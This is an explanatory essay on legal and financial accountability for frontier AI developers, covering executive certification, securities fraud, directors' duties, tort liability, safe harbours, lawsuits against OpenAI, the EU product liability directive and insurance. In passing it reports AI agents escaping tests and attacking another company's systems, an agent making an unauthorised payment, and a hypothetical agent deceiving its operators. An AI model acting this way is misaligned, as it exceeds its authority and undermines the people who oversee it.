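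Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies manipulated their accounting figures less but their real spending more, the same pattern found with clawbacks. They also found that pay shifted from bonuses and shares towards salary, which may have compensated executives for the added personal risk. Leonce Bargeron and colleagues found that American companies cut back on research and investment after the act, compared with British and Canadian companies. The act also changed audits and boards, among other things, so these studies can't isolate the effect of requiring executives to sign financial reports.

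This caution is a drawback at an ordinary company, but it might be welcome at a frontier developer if it meant that the chief executive refused to sign off on a release until someone had run the promised tests. It could also lead executives to avoid tests that might give them bad news, or to write vaguer frameworks. A certificate stating that the company had run each test in its framework would be easier to enforce than one stating that a model was safe.

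### Bans

An executive who loses a job can often find another. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about half of American financial advisers who committed misconduct left their firms, and 44% of those were working elsewhere in the industry within a year. An industry ban prevents this. In 2020 an American bank regulator banned John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, from banking for life and fined him $17.5 million.

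Banning executives works well in banking because a bank needs a licence and its regulator can remove its managers. Nobody needs a licence to run an AI company. A court can bar someone from serving as an officer or director of a listed company, but that person could still run a private AI developer.

### When a false safety claim is securities fraud

No one selling shares in the United States, even privately, may mislead buyers about facts that matter to their decision. Investors usually sue under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which covers all share trading, or Section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public.

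| What investors must prove | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| A false or misleading statement about a material fact | Yes | Yes |
| That the defendant knew it was false or was reckless | Yes | No |
| That they relied on it | Yes, but courts presume this for widely traded shares | Usually not |
| That it caused their loss | Yes | No, but the defendant can reduce damages by proving other causes |

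A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Courts usually dismiss lawsuits over vague boasts. Anthropic's claim to have "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, is probably too vague to support a case. A false claim that a new model had passed a specific test would be much riskier, especially if the company depended on that model for revenue.

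The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that Rule 10b-5 covers half-truths but not pure silence, so a developer can often avoid liability under it by saying nothing. AI laws that force developers to publish frameworks and test results therefore help investors as well as prosecutors, because they produce statements that investors can challenge as misleading.

Boeing's case shows that claims about physical safety can mislead investors. After the first 737 MAX crash, the company assured the public that the aircraft was safe. According to the SEC, it already knew that a flight-control system posed a continuing safety problem. In 2022, without admitting the SEC's findings, Boeing paid the agency $200 million and Dennis Muilenburg, its former chief executive, paid $1 million himself.

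Most American cases over false claims about AI have concerned what a product could do. In 2024 two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. In 2025 prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with raising more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand. Investors are also suing. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026) report in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* that AI cases made up more than 40% of the class actions that a Stanford database classed as "current trends" in 2025, a category that includes only some class actions.

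Investors in an AI developer may find it hard to prove how much a false safety claim cost them. Experts usually compare the fall in the company's share price with the change they would predict from an industry index. But as Johannesson and colleagues point out, AI news often moves share prices across the whole industry. If a safety failure at one developer made investors fear for every AI company, the index would fall too, and the comparison would understate the damage. If investors instead moved their money to rival developers, the comparison would overstate the damage.

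### What Anthropic's share sale changed

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and sold its shares in November, raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Rule 10b-5 already applied to the company's private share sales. Section 11 now applies too, and it can make the company liable even for an honest mistake. State AI law is more lenient; Illinois, for example, exempts false safety statements made in good faith, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

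Section 11 damages are based on how far shares fall below their offering price. Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, 17% above the offering price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), so the offering price was about $83. The shares would have to fall about 15% from that close before anyone had a Section 11 claim. If a material safety statement in the filing proved false and the price fell to 10% below $83 on the news, damages could reach about $8.1 billion, four times the 3% fine in the worked example.

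The filing also contains many warnings that would help Anthropic in court, because an investor could hardly claim later that the company had hidden these problems. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) counts about 94 pages of risks in a document of roughly 300. Anthropic warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline as a result. It also discloses that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment, according to Gadinis (2026) in *Berkeley Law professor*.

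However, warnings do not excuse a false statement about the past. The founders write in their opening letter that Anthropic held back its most capable model until it had built satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue". A court could check this claim against the company's records. Courts have also let investors sue over warnings that presented an event as a hypothetical risk when it had already happened.

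Because Anthropic is a listed company, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its finance chief must also certify its quarterly and annual reports. The certification covers the whole report, including anything material about safety, so Amodei could be personally liable for certifying a report containing a safety claim he knew was false.

Investors rarely recover close to their full damages. The median American securities class action settled for about $14 million in 2024. Private suits still return far more money than the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does. Labaton, a law firm that represents investors, puts settlements in 2024 at $3.7 billion, compared with $345 million from SEC enforcement. The company or its insurers usually pay, so current shareholders end up compensating former ones.

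Directors who sign a registration statement are personally liable under Section 11 unless they can show they investigated it reasonably. But Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs out of their own pockets.

### Directors' duty of oversight

Directors also have duties to the company itself. Most large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, a Delaware judge said that directors could be liable if they made no good-faith effort to learn whether the company was obeying the law. Later courts added that directors are liable if they consciously ignore warning signs, and in 2023 a judge extended the duty to executives. A shareholder sues on the company's behalf, and any money goes to the company.

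Shareholder suits accusing directors of failing to oversee their company used to fail almost always. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. In 2021, a judge let a similar case proceed against Boeing's directors, who had not set up a system for monitoring aircraft safety. They settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

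A frontier developer's board would struggle to argue that model safety was a minor matter. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, so it probably could not lose for the same reason Blue Bell's board did. A board that received an Illinois audit report describing serious violations and did nothing would be at greater legal risk, because the report would be evidence that the directors knew about them.

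Delaware law also forbids directors to knowingly break the law because it is profitable. If a board decided to skip a promised test because California could fine the company only $1 million, the directors would be breaching their duty of loyalty to the company. Even a small fine makes the conduct illegal, so a shareholder could sue the directors for the much larger harm the company suffered. The shareholder would need evidence of what the board knew.

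Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Gadinis cites a Delaware decision from July 2026 that contrasts this with the duty of directors of ordinary corporations to focus solely on shareholders' wealth. Anthropic's directors can therefore delay a model for the public's sake without showing that shareholders will gain financially. But only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue them for failing to do so. Shareholders who sue need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, according to the software company SoftwareSeni. The $2 million alternative applies only to listed companies, so Anthropic's share sale made such suits much easier to bring.

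### Founders, trusts and foundations

Shareholders who are angry about a safety failure can vote out the directors at many companies, but not at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special classes of share that carry votes but no right to profits. One lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elect most of the board. The other gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Public shareholders can never hold more than 49.9% of that vote, as Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

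Independence from shareholders can help safety because the trust's directors can delay a release even if that lowers the share price. But it also lets them ignore a fall in the share price caused by a safety failure. The founders and employees can together overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Outside shareholders have little power to make the trust do its job, because they can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year (Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and another senior officer ultimately decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must also approve it when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Sharma recommends that boards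 require a written reason before anyone overrides a pause, and set penalties for executives who bypass safeguards.

Founders who own a lot of stock share more of the company's gains and losses than other decision-makers do. Each Anthropic co-founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company, judging by the share counts Lichtenberg reports. A $2.04 billion fine would cost each of them about $29 million. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would reduce that loss to about $6 million. The pledge would also reduce their profit from skipping a test by 80%, so money would matter less to them either way.

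At OpenAI, by contrast, a non-profit foundation appoints the board. The foundation could remove an executive who broke the safety framework, but outside investors cannot force it to.

Elon Musk's SpaceX, which absorbed the AI developer xAI in February 2026, gives its shareholders even less recourse. Musk holds 85.1% of the voting power, according to the National Law Review. The law professor Mohsen Manesh writes in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) that shareholders cannot sue as a class and that most fraud claims go to private arbitration. A shareholder needs 3% of the stock to sue directors on the company's behalf, a stake worth about $37 billion at the valuation Manesh uses. Fortune (2026) concluded that only Musk was likely to own that much.

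SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, and lawyers disagree about whether a Delaware company could impose arbitration too. *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (2026), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that it could. A reply on the same site, *Rebuttal to “Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses”*, argues that a 2025 amendment to Delaware law forbids it for shareholders' federal claims. The SEC stopped blocking share sales over such clauses in September 2025, according to Intelligize's *SpaceX Goes Where No Issuer Has Gone Before*.

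Regulators can penalize an executive no matter who controls the company's votes, so a version of the Senior Managers regime would suit founder-controlled developers better than clawbacks or shareholder suits. But the fines would have to be far larger than those in banking. Each Anthropic co-founder's shares were worth about $23 billion at the close of the first day of trading, and someone that rich would probably fear a ban from the industry much more than a fine like Muilenburg's.

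## Liability to people who are harmed

A patient harmed when an AI agent disables a hospital's computers can recover money only through tort law, which lets injured people sue those who harmed them. Unlike investors who lose money over a false safety claim, the patient did not choose to get involved. If the patient wins, the court orders the developer to pay damages, usually enough to make up for the harm.

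Each precaution a developer takes lowers the damages it can expect to pay. The state AI laws cap fines but not damages, and people who are harmed can sue without waiting for an official to bring a case. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI providers, suggests in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general".

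### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American courts already apply a general duty of reasonable care to AI developers. Courts reserve strict liability mostly for a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and for some defective products.

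In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for reasonable care. Under this formula, it is careless to leave out a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

Suppose the developer in the worked example can test its model for zero, four or eight weeks. Every four weeks of testing costs the developer $500 million, and an accident would do $10 billion of harm to third parties.

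| Testing | Cost of testing | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Developer's total cost, strict liability | Developer's total cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Four weeks | $500 million | 2% | $200 million | $700 million | $500 million |
| Eight weeks | $1 billion | 1% | $100 million | $1.1 billion | $1 billion |

The first four weeks of testing cost $500 million and prevent $800 million of expected harm, so a developer that skips them is careless by Hand's formula. The next four weeks also cost $500 million but prevent only $100 million of expected harm, so reasonable care doesn't require them. Testing for four weeks is the developer's cheapest choice under both strict liability and negligence. But under negligence, a developer that has tested for four weeks owes victims nothing, so they bear the remaining $200 million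 of expected harm.

The choice between strict liability and negligence also affects two other decisions. The first is whether to adopt a new safeguard. Suppose the developer's engineers invent one that costs $50 million and lowers the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. Under strict liability, adopting it saves the developer $100 million in expected damages. Under negligence it saves nothing, because no plaintiff will accuse the developer of leaving out a safeguard that nobody else has heard of. The second decision is whether to release the model at all. If the model would earn $150 million after the cost of testing, the developer would release it under negligence but hold it back under strict liability, where it would expect to pay $200 million in damages.

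The law professor Gabriel Weil relies mainly on the point about new safeguards. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make frontier models reliable. A plaintiff would therefore struggle to prove that the developer should have taken a better precaution, and only strict liability would push developers to find one. He rejects the objection that strict liability would stifle innovation, arguing that a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable. But a developer under strict liability pays for all the harm its model does and collects only part of the benefit, because users and the people they help get much of it for free. Strict liability might therefore hold back some models that society would be better off having.

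American courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability for AI without new legislation. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that they would probably refuse as long as they saw AI as socially useful. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts rarely extend the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Product liability law is a more likely route because it is partly strict in many states. However, courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it is built into a physical one.

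### How safety rules enter a negligence case

Fifteen years before the barge case, Hand ruled against the owner of tugboats that missed a storm warning because they had no working radios. Most tugboats had no radio either, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force, because courts consider what was reasonable as well as what was common.

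A developer that skips a test therefore can't defend itself simply by pointing out that its rivals skip it too. If its rivals do run the test, its position is worse, because courts treat departing from an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of carelessness. Each developer that adopts a test makes skipping it riskier for the others, which works against the competitive pressure to release early.

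If a company broke a law meant to protect people from the kind of harm that followed, courts often treat the breach as strong or even conclusive proof of negligence, which lawyers call negligence per se. Four of the suits against OpenAI make this argument based on California's ban on encouraging suicide, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. A plaintiff could try the same with SB 53 if a developer skipped a test it had promised in its safety framework and the model then helped someone carry out a cyberattack. The developer might answer that SB 53 was meant to prevent catastrophes, not smaller attacks.

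Even if a court accepted that answer, the framework would still be awkward for the developer because it shows that the company knew about the risk, was able to run the test and thought it worth running. Jurors can understand a broken promise even if they can't judge whether a test was scientifically necessary. From 2028, plaintiffs will also be able to read the published Illinois audits.

Suppose that plaintiffs have a 40% chance of proving carelessness against a developer that skipped the four weeks of testing. The developer's expected damages are $400 million, which is less than the $500 million it saves by skipping the test, so it skips. If skipping the test also violates the developer's framework, and that raises the plaintiffs' chance to 70%, expected damages rise to $700 million and the developer runs the test. The framework adds $300 million to the expected cost of skipping, while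 SB 53's fine for the violation adds at most $1 million.

Breaking a safety framework hurts a developer's legal defense more than following it helps. Courts usually treat compliance with safety rules as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability, so a developer could fully follow a weak framework and still lose a lawsuit. That should discourage weak frameworks, but lawsuits, like SB 53's fines, also give companies a reason to write vague ones.

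### Proving who caused the harm

A plaintiff has to connect the developer's conduct to the injury. Someone whose bank password is stolen with the help of an AI model may never learn that a model was involved, let alone which one. Several companies may also share responsibility, including those that trained, adapted and deployed the model.

AI agents add to the difficulty because they choose their own steps. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He had authorised the search but not the payment, and no engineer had foreseen that deal. Courts normally limit damages to foreseeable harm, so the developer could argue that the deal was unforeseeable. Some scholars reply that liability requires only that agents'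 mistakes be foreseeable in general.

Yao wants courts to use the record of what the user and the agent wrote and did to find the point where the agent departed from its assigned task. That would help plaintiffs only if developers keep such records and have to hand them over. In some cases, the circumstances of the harm may be enough to show a fault. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer a fault without examining the software. In California, a law called AB 316 prevents defendants from escaping liability merely by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

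A developer can also argue that it shouldn't have to pay for harm caused by a criminal who misused its model. American courts increasingly excuse a company from liability for someone else's crime only if the crime was unforeseeable. Frontier developers publish long assessments of how criminals might misuse their models, so it is hard for them to argue that they couldn't have foreseen such misuse. But some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and states could split over AI in the same way.

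One test of developers' liability is a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is weaker once someone has alerted the company. In April 2026 a woman asked a California court to protect her from a former boyfriend who, she said, would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued, when it first heard of the danger. The judge ordered it to keep the account locked until a further hearing, Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports. Such an order can prevent harm more directly than an award of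 damages can.

### Harm too large to pay for

A company can't lose more than it has, and the economist Steven Shavell showed how this weakens liability in a 1986 article, "The Judgment Proof Problem". If the developer in the table had $4 billion in assets, the $10 billion accident would cost it only $4 billion. Skipping the tests would then cost it an expected $400 million, less than the $500 million it would spend on them.

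Shavell also found that when a company has too few assets to cover the harm it might cause, negligence gives it a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. With $5.5 billion in assets, the developer expects to lose $550 million if it skips the tests. Under negligence, it can avoid that loss by spending $500 million on them. Under strict liability, it would still face a 2% chance of losing everything after testing, which brings the total expected cost to $610 million, so it skips the tests. In this example, a developer will test under negligence if it has at least $5 billion, but under strict liability only if it has at least $6.25 billion. This is an argument against applying Weil's preferred rule to start-ups, though it depends on courts being able to tell whether a developer was careful.

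Character.AI, which let people talk with AI characters, shows how little money may be left for victims. Investors once valued the company at over $1 billion. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued it after her 14-year-old son, a user, killed himself, and other families also sued. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several of the other families for undisclosed sums. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

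A jury could award that much to a single family. In a bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets are usually paid first, and injured people share what remains with the other creditors. Much of the company's value had also left long before, when Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 to license the technology and hire the founders. Much of that money went to Character.AI's investors. The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy. But a company worth $32 million loses no more from doing $320 million of harm than from doing $32 million, so damages give it no added reason to prevent the larger harm. Garcia's lawyers had also sued Google, as plaintiffs tend to do when the company closest to the harm can't pay.

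The largest developers have far more money, though a catastrophe could exceed even their resources. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider enormous awards unfair. Nobody could sue after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts or killed most people. The developer's managers would presumably be among the victims, so the prospect of paying damages would give them no additional reason to avoid such a catastrophe.

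Developers also escape liability for some smaller harms. If a model helps to mislead voters, no individual voter has an injury that a court would recognise. If a model costs ten million people $5 each, few of them will hire a lawyer, though a class action can sometimes combine their claims.

### Punitive damages after a near miss

Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law can't deter the largest harms by itself and that regulation has to deter them. Weil agrees about current law, but argues in a reply for the Institute for Law & AI that courts and legislators could change it. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes charging developers for the risk of a catastrophe when a related but much smaller accident occurs, while the company can still pay and the victims can still sue.

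The charge would take the form of punitive damages, which a court adds on top of compensation. In simplified form, the formula is

punitive damages = N × C ÷ Cₜ

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. C is the compensation owed for the accident before the court, and Cₜ is the total compensation the developer should have expected to pay for smaller accidents of this kind.

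Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so N is $1 billion. Suppose it should also be expected to cause five small accidents that do $10 million of harm each, so Cₜ is $50 million. Each accident then brings punitive damages of $1 billion × 10/50, or $200 million. Over the five accidents, these add up to $1 billion, the expected cost of the catastrophe. If the developer could halve the risk of catastrophe for $400 million, it would do so to save $500 million in punitive damages.

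The formula also limits the reward for preventing only the small accidents. If the developer eliminates four of the five but leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged, Cₜ falls to $10 million, and the last accident brings punitive damages of $1 billion. As *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains, the developer avoids punitive damages only if it eliminates every accident that a court could compensate. Weil would reduce this loophole by charging more for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. For example, a developer would pay more if its agent deceived its operators to steal $10 million than if its chatbot gave bad tax advice that caused $10 million in losses.

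A court would have to estimate N, and the award depends almost entirely on that estimate. If the jury thinks the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, each award falls from $200 million to $20 million. A harm-based fine has the same weakness. A rough estimate might still be better than compensation alone, which treats the risk as zero.

American law is another obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil wants them to be available without it. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the $200 million award is 20 times the compensation. A statute that set out the formula in advance would partly address the court's concern that defendants deserve fair notice of a penalty, but legislators can't override a constitutional limit.

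In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes two gaps in his proposal. The formula would never apply if a catastrophe came without smaller accidents first, and a court could not fairly make a developer pay for rapid progress that led its rivals to take less care. The proposal would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses or settle them privately before a jury could consider N, so it would depend on incident reports and whistleblowers, as regulators do.

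### Safe harbours and caps

Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy at the White House, thinks liability is the wrong way to deal with misuse of AI. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) compares AI to the telephone network. A victim of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, because the network has so many uses that no company could answer for all of them. He adds that only about half of the money from tort cases reaches the victims, that plaintiffs sue whichever company is richest, and that judges and juries with no expertise would set the first safety standards. Developers of open-weight models would fare worst, because a jury could always find that they should have kept the weights private.

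Ball proposes a safe harbour, which is protection from liability for companies that meet stated conditions. A government commission would license private organisations to set safety standards and audit developers against them every year. A developer that opted in and passed its audit would be immune from tort suits over its customers' misuse of its models. It would lose the immunity if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its auditor withdrew the certificate. The developer would remain liable for what its models do when it uses them itself, so the safe harbour would not have covered the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in 2026.

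In misuse cases, the certificate would replace the jury's judgment of reasonable care. The developer in the table would run whatever tests its auditor required and owe nothing afterwards, so it would have no financial reason to add the $50 million safeguard. It would at least know in advance what it had to do. Whether victims would be safer depends on how strict the auditors were, and developers would choose among competing auditors. To discourage developers from choosing lax auditors, Ball proposes that all of an auditor's clients lose their protection at once if the commission revokes the auditor's licence. The threat may not be credible if one auditor certifies most of the industry, because the commission might hesitate to expose every major developer to lawsuits.

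Ball mentions a milder version in which the immunity would not cover incidents above some limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, the developer could still be liable, or the court could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This would preserve developers' incentive to prevent the worst misuse. Kierans and colleagues would want developers to keep that incentive, and they point out that nuclear operators with inadequate security remain liable for harm caused by intruders.

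In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded frontier developers from liability for critical harms, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, unless the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would only have had to publish safety and transparency reports, with no outside check of its safety work. SB 3444 would have weakened liability for the disasters that damages already deter least. Anthropic opposed the bill. SB 315, the AI safety law that Illinois did enact, gives developers no such immunity.

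The nuclear industry has had a liability cap since 1957, when Congress limited what it could owe for radiation accidents to the insurance available to it. Such a cap makes an industry easier to insure, and a government can ask for better safety practices in return. But on its own, a cap has the same effect as a shortage of assets. If a law limited the liability of the developer in the table to $3 billion, the developer would skip the tests, because skipping them would have an expected cost of only $300 million.

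### The suits against OpenAI

Most of the suits filed so far concern conversations with chatbots. In February 2026 a San Francisco court consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, and its partners filed four more suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Later that month the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued, alleging that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to stop taking the medication that kept her alive.

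The legal question in many of these cases resembles the one in the worked example. According to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*, plaintiffs in most of the suits allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early in May 2024, despite internal warnings, and squeezed months of safety testing into one week to beat Google to market. If a jury agreed and awarded large damages, other developers would see how much shortened testing can cost. But most tort cases settle, often confidentially, and other developers learn much less from a settlement.

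States have an easier case to prove. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, and is seeking up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe, especially for children. Iowa's suit adds a count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, an issue central to California's later suit.

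The states rely mainly on consumer protection law, so they can win penalties by proving that OpenAI misled people, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. New Mexico used this approach against Meta. A jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on the company for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, and in August 2026 a judge added $567 million in further relief, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That month Meta also agreed to a settlement with nearly every state that was worth up to $18 billion and included stronger protections for young users.

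Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the eight states are asking for changes to how ChatGPT works as well as money, and that some of them want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the developer can show that the models are aligned with human values. A judge may well doubt that a consumer protection law allows an order like that. OpenAI will probably argue, as Meta did, that the law protects its product's output as speech, that the people harmed were already in crisis, and that it has since added safeguards.

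OpenAI has changed ChatGPT since the first of these suits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued in August 2025. Within about a week OpenAI announced parental controls, which it introduced at the end of September. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and in August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. In October the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of these protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

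The timing suggests that the suits mattered, but OpenAI was also under pressure from the press, legislators and a group of 42 states investigating it. The changes also probably cost less than delaying a frontier model would have. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement as proof that a company was careless before. This rule helps because a developer that feared such evidence might leave a dangerous product as it was.

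### The European Union's new directive

EU countries must put a new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 that left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The directive covers software, including AI, whether a company sells it on a device or provides it over the internet. A developer is liable if a defect in its software injures someone, even if the developer was not careless. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so the directive could apply to cases like those over ChatGPT. People can also claim for damaged property, or for destroyed data that they did not use for work.

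Several of its rules address the difficulty of proving what an AI system did. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the person suffered. Lawyers will probably argue that the AI Act's duties for the most capable models are rules of this kind. If technical complexity makes a defect or its link to the injury excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the plaintiff shows that it is likely. The developer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

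The developer also remains responsible after the sale for defects in software that it still controls, including defects caused by an update or by the lack of a needed security update. This rule suits AI models, which developers change often. The old rules let countries cap a producer's total liability for identical defective products at €70 million or more, and the directive removes that option.

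A developer can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence. Developers may use this defence often because nobody understands these models well. It makes the directive less strict than Weil's proposal. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and it applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

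Kierans and colleagues note that in early 2025 the EU abandoned a proposed second directive that would have helped people sue over careless use of AI. Only individuals can claim under the directive it did adopt, so a company in Hugging Face's position, whose systems were attacked by a developer's escaped agents, would still have to rely on national negligence law.

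## Insurance as a source of safety requirements

Liability insurance pays the damages a company owes to people it has harmed, so victims can recover money even if the company has little of its own. Because the insurer pays for accidents, it has a reason to prevent them. Before selling a policy, the insurer can demand an audit, charge more for riskier conduct or refuse to cover the company. The policy can require particular tests and exclude losses caused by gross carelessness. After an accident, the insurer investigates and can refuse to pay if the company broke those terms.

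Some insurers also help reduce the risks they cover. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests cars, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. The economists Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found in 2021 that drivers who let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer.

### Moral hazard

Insurance also weakens the client's reason to take care, an effect economists call moral hazard. The developer in the last section could spend $500 million on four weeks of testing to lower the chance of a $10 billion accident from 10% to 2%. If it is uninsured and must pay for all the harm it causes, testing saves it $800 million in expected damages, so it tests. If an insurer covers the whole loss for a fixed premium, testing saves the developer nothing, so it skips the tests.

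An insurer that can verify the tests can solve this problem through its prices. Leaving aside its own costs and profit, it would charge $1 billion for a developer that skips the tests and $200 million for one that runs them, so testing would again save the developer $800 million. If the insurer can't verify the tests, it has to leave part of the loss with the developer. In this example, the developer tests only if it bears at least 62.5% of the damage, or $6.25 billion, so the insurance can cover at most $3.75 billion.

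The law also limits moral hazard. California bars insurers from paying for losses that a client wilfully causes, and Britain's financial regulator bans firms from insuring themselves against its fines.

### A model of when insurance reduces harm

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) models which of these two effects is stronger. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI products, though the company did not fund the research.

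The model starts from an ideal world in which companies are rational and well informed and courts work properly. There, liability alone makes a company take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and insurance can't improve on that. In the real world, distortions lead companies to take too little care. Insurance can then reduce harm, but only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates, which grows with the amount of cover.

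| Distortion | What an insurer can do | Trout's view of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Too few assets to pay for the harm | Charge now for damage the company could never pay for later | Affects start-ups more than the largest companies |
| A race for market share | Set a minimum standard for all its clients | Strong |
| Costly safety research that rivals can copy | Fund research for all its clients at once | Strong |
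| A reputation shared by the whole industry | Make clients check on one another | Strong |
| Overconfidence about rare disasters | Put a price on them | Strong |
| Hope of a government rescue | Have money and claims staff ready | Growing |

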